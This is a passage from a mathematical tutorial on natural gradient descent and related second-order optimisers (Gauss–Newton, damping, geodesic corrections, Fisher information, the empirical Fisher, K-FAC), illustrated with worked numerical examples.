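which is negative at every point more than 0.005 above the valley floor. In that region the loss curves downwards in some direction, and a quadratic model with this curvature has no minimum. The Newton step then leads to a saddle point of the model. From (0, 0.01) it goes to (−1, 0), away from the minimum, and h rises from 1.01 to 104. The full Gauss–Newton step from the same point is also too long. It goes to (1, 0), where h is 100. But JᵀJ is positive definite, so this step at least starts downhill, and a short enough version of it lowers the loss.

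The same construction works for other convex losses. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix is the average of JᵀH_LJ over the training examples, where H_L is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. For many common losses, this matrix equals the Fisher information matrix.

Martens speculates that dropping part of the Hessian might help for several reasons. If the loss is convex in the outputs and bounded below, negative curvature cannot continue far in any direction, so a step based on it is risky. The dropped part may also change sign quickly during training, because it depends on whether each prediction is above or below its target. Finally, the generalised Gauss–Newton contributions of different examples cannot cancel, which makes the matrix easier to estimate from a small sample of the data. The first two arguments concern how stable the curvature is over a distance, and they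 do not always justify dropping it. At (−1.2, 1), the dropped curvature was positive, and leaving it out made the step much worse.

### Damping and trust regions

A damped step adds a penalty on the Euclidean length of the step to the Gauss–Newton model:

minimise (z + Jd)ᵀ(z + Jd) + λdᵀd.

The solution satisfies (JᵀJ + λI)d = −Jᵀz, so damping adds a multiple of the identity to G before inverting it. The method is also known as Tikhonov regularisation, and in nonlinear least squares as the Levenberg–Marquardt method. From (−1.2, 1), a single damped step has the following results:

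| λ | New point | h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −3.84) | 2,343 |
| 0.1 | (0.18, −1.86) | 358 |
| 1 | (−0.78, 0.43) | 6.1 |
| 10 | (−1.01, 0.99) | 4.2 |
| 100 | (−1.06, 1.05) | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | (−1.14, 1.03) | 11.5 |

The best of these damped steps lowers h to 4.2, whereas shortening the undamped step gets no lower than 22.8. The difference comes from the eigenvalues of G, which at the starting point are about 677 across the valley and 0.15 along it. Damping multiplies the full step's component along each eigenvector by eigenvalue/(eigenvalue + λ). With λ = 10, the step keeps 98.5% of its movement across the valley, which removes most of the loss, and only 1.5% of its movement along the valley, which caused the overshoot. Shortening the step reduces both by the same fraction. Martens criticises rescaling because it also shortens the step in directions where it was already a reasonable length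 or too short.

No single value of λ suits the whole run. Near the minimum, a fixed λ of 10 would remove only about 2% of the remaining error along the valley per step, so reducing that error a thousandfold would take about 350 steps. Practical methods therefore reduce λ when the quadratic model predicts the loss well and raise it when the model predicts poorly. For the step with λ = 10, the model predicts that h will fall to 4.06, close to the actual 4.17, but for the undamped step it predicts zero when the actual value is 2,343.

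A trust-region method limits the step directly by minimising the same model subject to dᵀd ≤ r², where r is the radius within which the model seems reliable. If the limit is active, the argument used for a natural gradient step of fixed length again gives (JᵀJ + λI)d = −Jᵀz for some positive λ. A radius of about 0.186 gives the same step as λ = 10. Grosse's equivalence between limiting distance and penalising it applies here because the Gauss–Newton model is convex, even though h is not.

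The penalty's measure of distance also matters. If we replaced dᵀd with dᵀGd, the damped matrix would be (1 + λ)G, and damping would only shorten the step. Grosse also considers penalising the exact output distance instead of its quadratic approximation. If we minimise h itself with this penalty, the outputs move straight towards the origin however long the step is, but finding that step is generally as hard as the original problem.

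### Bending the step

Another repair is to keep the length of the step and bend its path. The curves that replace straight lines under a varying metric, like great circles on the globe, are called geodesics. Song, Song and Ermon (2018), in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance*, add a term for the geodesic's initial bend to the natural gradient step d:

θ ← θ + d − ½Γ(d, d).

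Here Γ, the Levi-Civita connection, is a quantity that depends on how G changes from point to point. For a pullback metric with Euclidean distance on the outputs, it has a simple form. Let q be the second derivative of the outputs along d. Then

Γ(d, d) = G⁻¹Jᵀq.

On the Rosenbrock function, only the second output is nonlinear, so q = (0, −20d₁²). Multiplying by G⁻¹Jᵀ, which equals J⁻¹ here, gives Γ(d, d) = (0, −2d₁²). The correction is therefore (0, d₁²), or (0, 4.84) for the full first step. It moves the end point from (1, −3.84) to (1, 1), so the corrected step reaches the minimum in one step.

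The second-order correction is exact for this function because geodesics under its pullback metric are straight lines in output space, and x₁ and x₂ are quadratic functions of the outputs. In general, each corrected step still has an error that grows with the cube of its length.

Song and colleagues want the result of training to depend less on how the model is parameterized. Following the geodesic exactly would remove this dependence at any step size. Over a run of fixed total length, halving the step size roughly halves the gap between the ordinary natural gradient path and this ideal, and cuts the gap for the corrected path to about a quarter.

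Computing the correction requires a second linear solve with G, which about doubles the computation per step. Song and colleagues also propose a version that needs only one solve because it uses the previous step inside Γ. This assumes that successive steps are similar, which is reasonable only when they are small. With full steps from (−1.2, 1), the one-solve version has no previous step to use at first, so it takes an uncorrected step to (1, −3.84). It then applies the correction one step too late and lands at (1, 5.84), where h is again 2,343. The third step reaches the minimum.

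They also test a midpoint method, which computes the natural gradient halfway along the step and uses it for the whole step. On the Rosenbrock function, this leads from (−1.2, 1) to (−0.1, 2.21), where h is about 485, lower than after the plain full step but still far higher than at the starting point.

Song and colleagues first fitted a two-parameter probability distribution written in four ways. The corrected methods gave more consistent results across the four versions than the ordinary natural gradient, and converged faster. They then trained deep networks on three sets of small greyscale images, where all the corrected methods made more progress per step. The geodesic version that needs less computation was usually the fastest in running time or close to it, although the midpoint method was faster on a digit classification task. On six simulated control tasks, the midpoint method and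 the full correction needed fewer interactions than the standard algorithm in most cases. These networks are small by current standards, and the experiments don't show whether the advantage holds for larger ones.

### Steepest descent or approximate second-order method

The full step fails, which leaves two ways to understand natural gradient descent. In the geometric view, the method approximates a smooth path of steepest descent through the space of predictions. Martens argues that it is better understood as a second-order method, like Newton's but with G in place of the Hessian.

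Martens argues mainly that the second-order view gives practical guidance. It provides a natural step size, the one that minimises the quadratic model, and it allows the use of damping methods that optimisation researchers developed for when such models are unreliable. He points to his earlier Hessian-free optimisation method, which applied damping to the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. Its updates made much more progress than undamped ones, even when the undamped updates had the best possible length. The damped steps on the Rosenbrock function show the same pattern.

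Geometry explains better why JᵀJ is a suitable matrix. Suppose we replace the model's parameters with a smooth, invertible function of them. Martens shows that matrices of the form JᵀAJ, where A depends only on the outputs and the data, then change in exactly the way needed for small steps to have the same effect on the model. The Hessian generally lacks this property unless the new parameters are a linear function of the old ones plus a constant. For example, Newton's method minimises the Rosenbrock loss in one step in the coordinates z, but needs five in x₁ and x₂. Grosse (2022), in *Lecture 3*, adds that a Euclidean metric on a network's outputs gives a pullback metric that is independent of how the network is parameterized, except at the output layer. Damping loses part of this advantage because the term λI brings back Euclidean distance between parameters, so measuring x₂ in different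 units would change the damped step.

The two views can also lead to the same algorithm. Song and colleagues note that Transtrum and others used the geodesic equation in 2011 to speed up nonlinear least squares, and later justified this use as a higher-order correction to Gauss–Newton. That justification assumes that one part of the map's curvature is small, but Song and colleagues find that this is not true for deep networks. *Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks* (2013) combines the two kinds of information by adding second-order information about the loss to the metric.

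Martens's view is more useful for choosing the length of a step, but he acknowledges that it doesn't fully explain why the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix works better than the Hessian in network training. He suggests that a quadratic model that is less accurate locally may take a "longer view" of the loss. The Rosenbrock function is a small example. After the first step, the loss is 4.7 with Newton's method and 2,343 with Gauss–Newton, but Gauss–Newton reaches the minimum in two steps while Newton's method takes five.

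## Fitting a probability distribution

The metric for the Rosenbrock function measured changes in the outputs by ordinary Euclidean distance. This distance can be misleading when a model's output is a probability distribution. A normal distribution has two parameters, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures its width. If σ = 0.1, raising μ by 1 moves the distribution ten widths to the right, so the old and new curves hardly overlap. If σ = 10, the same change moves it by a tenth of its width, and the two curves are almost identical.

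### Measuring the change in a distribution

The standard measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = E[log p(y) − log q(y)],

where E is the average over outcomes y that come from p. It is the average loss in log-probability from describing data with q when they really come from p. The divergence is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the strict sense, since KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ. But it depends only on the two distributions, not on the parameters we use to write them down.

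For two normal distributions with the same σ and means that differ by δ, the divergence is δ²/(2σ²). Moving the mean by 1 therefore gives a divergence of 50 when σ = 0.1 and 0.005 when σ = 10.

This difference can stretch a loss landscape. Suppose we fit the means of two independent normal distributions, one with σ = 0.1 and the other with σ = 10, by minimising the log loss, the average of −log p(y). Its curvature along each mean is 1/σ², which is 100 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so κ is 10,000.

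### The Fisher information matrix

To get a metric matrix from the KL divergence, take a distribution p with parameters θ and change them by a small d. Expanding the logarithm gives

KL(p_θ‖p_{θ+d}) ≈ −E[∇log p(y)]ᵀd − ½dᵀE[∇²log p(y)]d,

where ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives with respect to θ. The first term is zero. Since ∇log p is ∇p/p, its average under p is the sum of ∇p over all outcomes, and this sum is zero because the total probability is always 1. What remains is

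KL(p_θ‖p_{θ+d}) ≈ ½dᵀFd, with F = −E[∇²log p(y)].

F is the Fisher information matrix. It also has a second form. The second derivative of log p is ∇²p/p − ∇log p ∇log pᵀ, and the first part averages to zero for the same reason as before, so

F = E[∇log p(y) ∇log p(y)ᵀ].

In this form, dᵀFd is the average of a square, so it is never negative. It is zero only if the change d leaves the distribution the same to first order, as can happen in networks with redundant parameters. For a model that predicts y from an input x, F is the average of this matrix over the inputs. Martens notes that swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence leaves its second-order term unchanged, so the asymmetry of the divergence doesn't matter for small steps.

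For the normal distribution, log p(y) is −log σ − (y − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. With u = (y − μ)/σ, its derivatives with respect to μ and σ are u/σ and (u² − 1)/σ. The average of u² is 1, the average of (u² − 1)² is 2, and the average of their cross term u(u² − 1) is 0. Hence

F = diag(1/σ², 2/σ²),

a diagonal matrix with these two entries. Under this metric, the length of a step depends on its size relative to the current width σ.

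### The same step in different coordinates

Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, the expected log loss is

L = log σ + V/(2σ²), with V = 1 + μ²,

where V is the average squared distance of the data from μ. The plain gradient is (μ/σ², 1/σ − V/σ³). Multiplying by F⁻¹ gives the natural gradient,

(μ, (σ² − V)/(2σ)).

At μ = 1 and σ = 10, the plain gradient is (0.01, 0.098), so a step with η = 1 barely changes either parameter. The natural gradient is (1, 4.9), and a step with the same η moves μ to its correct value of 0 and σ to 5.1. At μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the plain gradient is (100, −1,990), so a learning rate large enough for plain gradient descent to make progress in the first case is far too large here.

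If we describe the width by log σ instead, the chain rule multiplies the second entry of the gradient by σ. The second diagonal entry of F is multiplied by σ² and becomes 2. The second entry of the natural gradient is therefore (σ² − V)/(2σ²), which is its earlier value divided by σ. But a small change in log σ changes σ by σ times as much, so the distribution changes exactly as before. With the plain gradient, both the step and the resulting change in σ are multiplied by σ. A small plain step in log σ therefore changes the width σ² times as much as a plain step in σ, which is 100 times as much when σ = 10.

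The table shows how much σ falls after one step from μ = 1 and σ = 10. It includes the variance σ² as a third way to describe the width.

| Coordinate for the width | Plain step, η = 0.01 | Natural step, η = 0.01 | Natural step, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.00098 | 0.0490 | 4.90 |
| log σ | 0.0975 | 0.0489 | 3.87 |
| σ² | 0.0000025 | 0.0491 | 8.59 |

The small natural steps match to within about half a percent, while the plain steps differ by a factor of about 40,000. The full natural steps also differ, because the relation between the coordinates is not close to linear over that distance. Martens derives a bound on this discrepancy that grows with the square of the step length.

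Starting from σ = 0.1 makes the failure dramatic. A full step moves σ to 10.05 if the coordinate is σ, and to 1.41 if it is σ². If the coordinate is log σ, the step goes to about 1.6 × 10⁴², and since log σ then falls by only about ½ per step, returning takes almost 200 steps. (Damping would limit the first step, as on the Rosenbrock function.)

Using the variance σ² as the parameter works best for this problem. Once μ is correct, a full step sets σ² to V, so two full steps reach the optimum from any starting point, because the first corrects μ and the second corrects σ². If the parameter is σ instead, a full step replaces σ with the average of σ and V/σ, which is the ancient method for computing the square root of V. With V = 1, six steps bring σ from 10 to within 0.00001 of 1.

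### A plateau that depends on the coordinates

The Fisher matrix can also help where the loss is nearly flat. Consider a choice between two outcomes, success and failure, with a success probability of

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

The parameter θ is the logit, the logarithm of the odds. Suppose we want to maximize the probability of success, p, so the loss is 1 − p. At θ = −5, p is about 0.0067, and its slope with respect to θ, p(1 − p), is about 0.0066. Plain gradient descent with η = 1 takes about 160 steps to reach even odds from there, and about 22,000 from θ = −10.

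The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure. The Fisher information is the average of its square, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This equals the slope, so the natural gradient of p is 1 at every θ. With η = 1, reaching even odds takes 5 steps from θ = −5 and 10 steps from θ = −10.

Newton's method goes the wrong way here. The loss has negative curvature at θ = −5, and the Newton step leads to about −6.01.

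This improvement has two limits. First, it depends on the loss. If we instead minimise the log loss on data containing only successes, the plain gradient at θ = −5 has size 0.99, so there is no plateau to remove. Dividing it by the Fisher information gives a step of about 149, which is far too long.

Second, a learner that has to discover which outcome is good must estimate the slope by trying. A success happens about once in 149 trials. The natural gradient estimate from a single trial is 149 after a success and zero after a failure. Its average is the correct value of 1, but the metric doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to see a success.

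### Policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program chooses actions to collect rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so progress in raising the expected reward can slow on the same kind of plateau. *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) used as the metric the Fisher matrix of the action probabilities, averaged over states weighted by how often the policy visits them.

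Kakade also showed that the natural gradient is the vector of weights in a least-squares fit. The fit approximates the long-run values of the actions by a linear function whose features are the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in θ apart from a normalising term, an infinitely long step along the natural gradient leads to a policy that always chooses the action with the highest fitted value, while the plain gradient leads only to an action that is better than average.

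Kakade compared the two methods on a problem with two states. The plain gradient first learned to stay in the less rewarding state. The share of time spent in the better state fell from 20% to one part in ten million, so learning there almost stopped. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster. These runs used exact gradients, which avoided the sampling problem. In Tetris, where the program had to learn from play, the natural gradient also improved the policy drastically, while the plain gradient did poorly. In a smaller version of the game, the plain gradient eventually matched the natural gradient's performance.

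In a third experiment, a simple control task, the natural gradient reached a given cost about a thousand times faster. However, rescaling the parameters by a factor of 10 changed its learning curves. Kakade attributes this to the weighting by state frequencies, but that is doubtful because the frequencies depend on the policy and not on how it is parameterized, so the averaged matrix still changes as invariance requires. Kakade also added about 0.001 times the identity to F in every simulation, which alone breaks the invariance. In the example with two outcomes, the same addition at θ = −10 would shrink the natural gradient from 1 to about 0.04 and bring back most of the plateau.

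### What Chentsov's theorem singles out

Amari's geometric reason for using the Fisher matrix is that it is the only invariant metric for the parameters of probability distributions, which is true only for a particular kind of invariance. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) points out that every Riemannian metric transforms correctly under a smooth change of parameters. For example, measuring a change in a distribution by the sum of squared changes in its probabilities doesn't depend on the choice of parameters either, but it gives a different metric from Fisher's.

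The additional requirement is that splitting an outcome at random should not change the distance between two distributions. Suppose a forecast gives probabilities for rain and no rain. If we toss a fair coin whenever it rains, we can count "rain and heads" and "rain and tails" as separate outcomes. The coin tells us nothing about the forecast, so the distance between two forecasts should stay the same.

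If the probabilities p_a change by small amounts u_a, the squared length under the Fisher metric is

Σ u_a²/p_a.

Splitting rain into two halves replaces its term u²/p with two terms of (u/2)²/(p/2), which still add up to u²/p. In the sum of squared changes, however, the term u² becomes 2(u/2)² = u²/2.

Chentsov's theorem states that the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric, up to a constant factor, that preserves lengths under every such splitting of outcomes in fixed proportions. The proof starts from the uniform distribution on N outcomes, where the squared length must be a constant α_N times Σu_a² because relabelling the outcomes must not change lengths. Splitting each outcome into k equal parts then shows that α_{kN} = kα_N, so α_N is proportional to N. A distribution with probabilities k_a/N becomes uniform on N outcomes when each outcome a is split into k_a equal parts, so its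 squared length is a constant times Σu_a²/p_a. Continuity extends the formula to all other probabilities.

Other versions of the theorem state the requirement differently. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) requires the metric to be invariant under sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that keep all the information about the parameters. Forgetting the coin toss is one example. In a version from *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012), processing the data, such as by merging or blurring outcomes, must never increase the distance between distributions.

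Chentsov's theorem needs further conditions when the data are continuous. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) describes a version for smooth, positive densities on a compact space of at least two dimensions, which requires invariance under every smooth, invertible relabelling of the data. The paper argues that this requirement is too strong for exponential families, which include the normal distributions. Relabelling y as y³, for example, turns a normal distribution into one that isn't normal. The paper proposes a weaker requirement that involves only the family's own summaries of the data.

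None of these conditions involves a loss. The theorem is a good reason to measure changes in a distribution with the Fisher metric if all that matters is how easily one could tell the old distribution from the new one using data.

### Learning from each example once

Amari's argument for speed is a statistical one. Suppose examples arrive one at a time, and the learner uses each of them once, with a step size of 1/t for example number t:

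θ ← θ − (1/t)F⁻¹∇ℓ_t,

where ℓ_t is the log loss on that example. If θ is the mean μ of a normal distribution with known σ, the gradient is (μ − y_t)/σ² and F⁻¹ is σ². The update becomes

μ ← μ + (y_t − μ)/t,

which is simply the running average of the data. Its variance after t examples is σ²/t. According to the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below F⁻¹/t, so the running average is as accurate as possible.

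The plain gradient with the same step sizes moves μ by (y_t − μ)/(σ²t). When σ = 10, about 87% of the starting error remains after a million examples.

In the 1996 paper, Amari proves that the natural gradient rule reaches the Cramér–Rao bound for a general network in the long run. This property, called Fisher efficiency, means that a learner that sees each example only once eventually does as well as the best method that keeps all the data. In his 1998 paper, Amari suggests that plateaus in network training might also disappear or become less serious with the natural gradient.

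Martens lists four caveats to the proof. It assumes that θ converges to the global optimum, which is not guaranteed for a neural network. It needs F for the full training distribution, which would require a pass over all the data at each step, while practical methods estimate F from small samples. It measures the error in the parameters instead of the loss, although converting the result shows that, for n parameters, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by about n/(2t). It also assumes that the model reproduces the data distribution exactly at the optimum.

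Martens shows that plain stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size also achieves this asymptotic rate if one averages all the parameter values along the way, although Amari et al. (2000), in *Adaptive Method of Realizing Natural Gradient Learning for Multilayer Perceptrons*, write that the conventional method is not Fisher efficient. A larger step adds more noise to each value, but it also makes successive values less alike, so more of the noise averages out. In the long run the two effects cancel exactly.

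Martens's upper bound for the averaged method is about n/t, twice Amari's figure. For the mean of a normal distribution, the bound is loose by that factor of two, because the variance of the averaged plain iterates also approaches σ²/t.

A good metric helps by removing the starting error quickly. Martens analyses this for a quadratic loss with constant gradient noise, comparing plain averaging with averaging that uses G = H. In both cases, the bound contains a term that depends on the starting point and shrinks as 1/t². If the starting error lies along the direction of lowest curvature, this term is κ² times larger for plain averaging, or 10,000 times larger at κ = 100. Martens argues that this term may matter more in practice than the noise term, because training often stops long before the noise term dominates. Fisher efficiency is therefore a weak argument for the natural gradient, and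 the case for its speed depends on how well F matches the curvature.

### When the Fisher matrix is a Gauss–Newton matrix

For many models trained with the log loss, the Fisher matrix F equals the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, the average of JᵀH_LJ, where H_L is the second derivative of the log loss with respect to the outputs z, for the observed y. F has the same form but replaces H_L with its average over outcomes y drawn from the model.

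The two matrices are therefore equal whenever H_L doesn't depend on y. Martens shows that this holds for exponential families if the outputs z are the natural parameters, meaning that

log p(y) = zᵀT(y) − log Z(z)

for some function T of the data and a normalising term Z, plus any term that doesn't involve z. Since the first term is linear in z, only log Z contributes to the second derivative, and it doesn't involve y.

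Squared error is one such case, since it is the log loss of a normal distribution with a fixed σ, and both matrices are the average of JᵀJ/σ². The pullback metric for the Rosenbrock function was therefore also the Fisher matrix of a model that predicts two numbers with normal noise. Another case is classification with logits as outputs, where H_L is diag(π) − ππᵀ and π is the vector of predicted probabilities. With two outcomes and one logit, H_L reduces to p(1 − p).

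The equality can fail if the outputs are other parameters of the same distribution. Martens takes a normal distribution with outputs μ and log σ². At μ = 0 and σ = 1, an observation of y = 2 gives

H_L = [[1, 2], [2, 2]],

whose determinant is −2. The loss then curves downwards in some direction, so it isn't convex in the outputs and the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix is undefined. The Fisher matrix at the same point is diag(1, ½), which is a valid metric.

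Even when the two matrices are equal, they may differ from the Hessian, since both omit the curvature of the map from parameters to outputs. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the difference in terms of the residuals, which measure how far the predictions are from the data. If the model fits every example perfectly, the difference is zero.

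### The empirical Fisher

Computing F involves an average over outcomes from the model. Many programs instead use the observed label y_n of each training example:

F̂ = average of ∇log p(y_n) ∇log p(y_n)ᵀ.

Machine learning researchers call this matrix the empirical Fisher. It is convenient because training computes gradients for the observed labels anyway. But as Kunstner and colleagues stress, the labels come from the data, not the model, so F̂ isn't an estimate of F. Some statisticians use the name for a different matrix, the true Fisher matrix averaged over the training inputs.

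Martens shows the problem with one parameter and one data point. The model is a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the observation is 0. The loss is ½θ² plus a constant, with gradient θ. Its curvature is 1, and so is F, but F̂ is θ². The two updates are

θ ← (1 − η)θ with F, and θ ← θ − η/θ with F̂.

With η = 0.1, the first reduces the error by 10% at every step. The second only reduces an error of 10 to 9.99, so it is very slow far from the minimum. Near the minimum it overshoots, taking an error of 0.01 to −9.99, and no fixed η makes it settle at zero.

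Small steps taken with the empirical Fisher matrix F̂ are invariant under a change of parameters, just as they are with the Fisher matrix F, but this invariance guarantees little. In least-squares problems with unit variance, F̂ weights each example by its squared residual. Badly fitted examples therefore make F̂ large, even though the residuals have no effect on F in a linear model.

Kunstner and colleagues argue that F̂ approaches F near the minimum, as its defenders claim, only if the model can reproduce the true distribution and there is enough data to find it. For example, suppose we fit the mean of a normal distribution with an assumed standard deviation of 1 to data whose actual standard deviation is 10. At the best mean, F is 1 but F̂ is 100. If a model has enough parameters to fit every label almost perfectly, its individual gradients are all close to zero, so F̂ is also close to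 zero while the Hessian generally isn't.

A model can be accurate despite such a mismatch. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression, a linear model for classification, to artificial data. When the data matched the model's assumptions, F̂ was close to F and accuracy was 73%. Accuracy was higher, at least 85%, on the data that didn't match, but F̂ could be far from F.

They then compared the two matrices as preconditioners for linear models on seven small datasets. Each method ran for 100 steps from θ = 0, with the best step size and damping from a grid search. On a1a, a classification dataset, F̂ was a good substitute for F. On a breast cancer dataset, its direction was right but its step lengths were poor, and on Boston house prices the two updates sometimes pointed in almost opposite directions. Starting at θ = 0 favoured F̂ on the classification tasks, because all predicted probabilities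 are ½ there, which makes the two matrices equal. In further Boston runs, F̂ worked about as well as F from starting points near the minimum but was much slower from distant ones.

Kunstner and colleagues chose these small problems, which have no gradient noise, as counterexamples to the usual arguments. They don't show that F̂ fails in large networks, where methods based on it have worked well in practice, but they undermine the usual explanation for that success, which is that F̂ approximates the curvature.

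Kunstner and colleagues suggest another explanation. When each step uses a randomly chosen example, F̂ is, up to a constant factor, the covariance of the noisy gradient plus the outer product of the true gradient with itself. Dividing by F̂ shortens steps in directions where the gradient is unreliable. The optimiser Adam divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which its inventors describe as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. In Martens's example, dividing by the square root of F̂ gives steps of constant length η. This avoids the huge jumps near zero, but the method still never settles unless η shrinks.

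Estimating the true Fisher matrix need not take more computation than using the observed labels. For each input, one can draw a label at random from the model's own predictions and use its gradient in place of the gradient for the observed label. This estimate is noisy but correct on average. Some programs use the model's most likely label instead, which can fail completely. With squared error, the most likely output is the prediction itself, so every gradient is zero and the matrix is too.

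## One network layer with correlated inputs

The full Fisher matrix is often too large to store or invert, even for a single layer of a neural network. The usual solution is to split it into two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. The inputs alone can stretch a loss landscape badly, even in a linear regression with two weights.

### Two correlated inputs

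Suppose a model predicts wᵀx from two inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The correct weights are w*, and e = w − w* is the weight error. The expected squared error, with the usual factor of ½, is

L = ½E[(eᵀx)²] = ½eᵀAe, with A = E[xxᵀ] = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

This is a quadratic loss whose Hessian is the correlation matrix of the inputs. Its curvature is 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1), so κ = 19.

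If the weight error is (1, 0), the gradient Ae is (1, 0.9), about 42° off the direct line to the solution. The second weight is already correct, but the gradient changes it almost as much as the first because the two inputs are strongly correlated. With the best fixed step size of 1, the error goes from (1, 0) to (0, −0.9) and then to (0.81, 0), so each step corrects one weight but introduces an error in the other. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 66 steps.

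Whitening removes the problem by replacing the inputs x with x̄ = A^(-1/2)x, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The same prediction is then vᵀx̄, where v = A^(1/2)w. The gradient now equals the error in v, about (0.85, 0.53), so gradient descent moves straight toward the solution and reaches it in one step of size 1. In the original weights, this step multiplies the gradient by A⁻¹, which turns (1, 0.9) back into (1, 0).

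Standardising the inputs would not help here, since they already have mean 0 and variance 1. It does help when the means are far from zero. For example, two uncorrelated inputs with variance 1 and mean 3 give A = [[10, 9], [9, 10]], which is ten times the matrix above and has the same κ of 19. We follow Offergeld and Ahmad in calling E[xxᵀ] a correlation matrix whether or not the inputs have mean zero.

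### Skew from the data and skew from the loss

With several outputs, the weights form a matrix W and the prediction is Wx. The loss may also weight the output errors unequally:

L = ½E[(Wx − y)ᵀS(Wx − y)],

where S is symmetric and positive definite. If D is the difference between W and the best weights, the gradient is SDA. The data multiply the error by A on the right, and the loss multiplies it by S on the left. To recover D, we need both inverses: S⁻¹(SDA)A⁻¹ = D.

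The two kinds of skew multiply, because each curvature of this loss is an eigenvalue of S times an eigenvalue of A. Suppose there are two outputs and S has the same entries as A. The curvatures are then 3.61, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.01, so κ is 361. Plain gradient descent takes 1,247 steps for a thousandfold reduction. Correcting for the inputs alone reduces this to 66 steps, and correcting for both reduces it to one.

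### Deriving the Kronecker factorisation

A layer multiplies its inputs a by its weight matrix W to give s = Wa, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to s. One entry of a is always 1, so W includes the biases. Backpropagation computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to s. For a single example, the gradient with respect to W is gaᵀ, so the derivative with respect to the weight W_ij is g_i a_j.

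The Fisher matrix averages products of such derivatives, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Its entry for the weights W_ij and W_kl is

E[g_i a_j g_k a_l] = E[(a_j a_l)(g_i g_k)].

This is still exact. The factorisation needs two assumptions.

The first is that we can treat each layer separately, setting to zero every entry that pairs weights from different layers. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, justify this by looking at the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which the update uses. An entry of the inverse is large only if one derivative helps to predict another when all the remaining derivatives are known. The most useful predictors should be in the same layer, followed by those in neighbouring layers. In a small network for recognising digits, the large entries of the inverse were mostly for pairs of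 weights in the same or neighbouring layers, although those of the Fisher matrix itself were not.

The second assumption is that products of inputs are statistically independent of products of output gradients. The average of the product then becomes a product of averages:

E[(a_j a_l)(g_i g_k)] ≈ E[a_j a_l] E[g_i g_k] = A_jl S_ik,

where A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ggᵀ]. The layer's whole matrix is then the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which one builds by replacing each entry A_jl of A with the block A_jl S.

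A Kronecker product is easy to invert, because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. Applying this inverse to the gradient amounts to multiplying it by a small matrix on each side:

W ← W − η S⁻¹(∇_W L)A⁻¹.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two factors have a million entries each. Inverting each factor takes on the order of 10⁹ operations, compared with 10¹⁸ for the full matrix.

Heskes had derived a similar approximation in 2000 and given it a geometric meaning. Under this metric, the squared length of a weight change ΔW is

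E[(ΔW a)ᵀS(ΔW a)].

The vector ΔW a is the change in the layer's outputs, and S weights it by its average effect on the network's predictions.

### How good the approximation is

The factorisation is exact for the linear regression with weighted errors. The loss is the log loss of a normal distribution with covariance S⁻¹, so g depends only on the label noise and not on the inputs.

In classification the second assumption usually fails, because the size of g depends on how confident the prediction is, which depends on the input. In a model with two outcomes, a single weight equal to 1, and an input that is 1 or 3 with equal probability, the Fisher information is the average of p(1 − p)x², about 0.30. The factorised version multiplies the average of p(1 − p) by the average of x² and gives 0.60, twice the true value, so the step is half as long as it should be.

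Martens and Grosse express the error through cumulants, which measure how much variables interact beyond their pairwise correlations. These are zero for jointly normal variables, so the error is small if the inputs and gradients are close to normal. In the middle four layers of their digit network, the errors totaled about 2,894, and the upper bound from the cumulants was about 4,135. They call the approximation a major one that probably never becomes exact under realistic assumptions, but they found that it captures the coarse structure of the Fisher matrix.

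### How K-FAC works

Martens and Grosse call their method K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature. The input factor A comes from the ordinary forward pass. The gradient factor S requires labels drawn from the model, and so one extra backward pass. In their experience, the empirical Fisher works less well. K-FAC keeps running averages of both factors, which can draw on far more data than a single batch without taking more memory. After the first few steps, the newest batch has a weight of 5% in these averages. In their experiments, Martens and Grosse used an eighth of each batch for these statistics and recomputed the inverses only every 20 steps, because the curvature changes slowly.

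Damping needs more care. Adding λI to A ⊗ S gives a sum of two Kronecker products, which is harder to invert. K-FAC therefore damps each factor separately:

(A + π√λ I) ⊗ (S + (√λ/π) I).

The number π balances the two terms. Its square is the average eigenvalue of A divided by the average eigenvalue of S.

Factored damping is much stronger than ordinary damping with the same λ. In the example with κ = 361, π is 1. With λ = 0.01, ordinary damping raises the middle curvature from 0.19 to 0.20, while factored damping raises it to 2.0 × 0.2 = 0.40. Martens and Grosse found that factored damping often worked better than the exact version, for reasons they described as "still somewhat mysterious to us".

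K-FAC then adjusts the length of the proposed step Δ by minimising a quadratic model of the loss that uses the exact Fisher matrix F. This requires only the number ΔᵀFΔ, which is quick to compute on a small batch. In one test, the proposed step without this adjustment lowered the loss only when the damping was very strong. K-FAC also adapts λ to the accuracy of the quadratic model, as other damped methods do. To add momentum, it uses the combination of the new proposal and the previous step that minimises the quadratic model.

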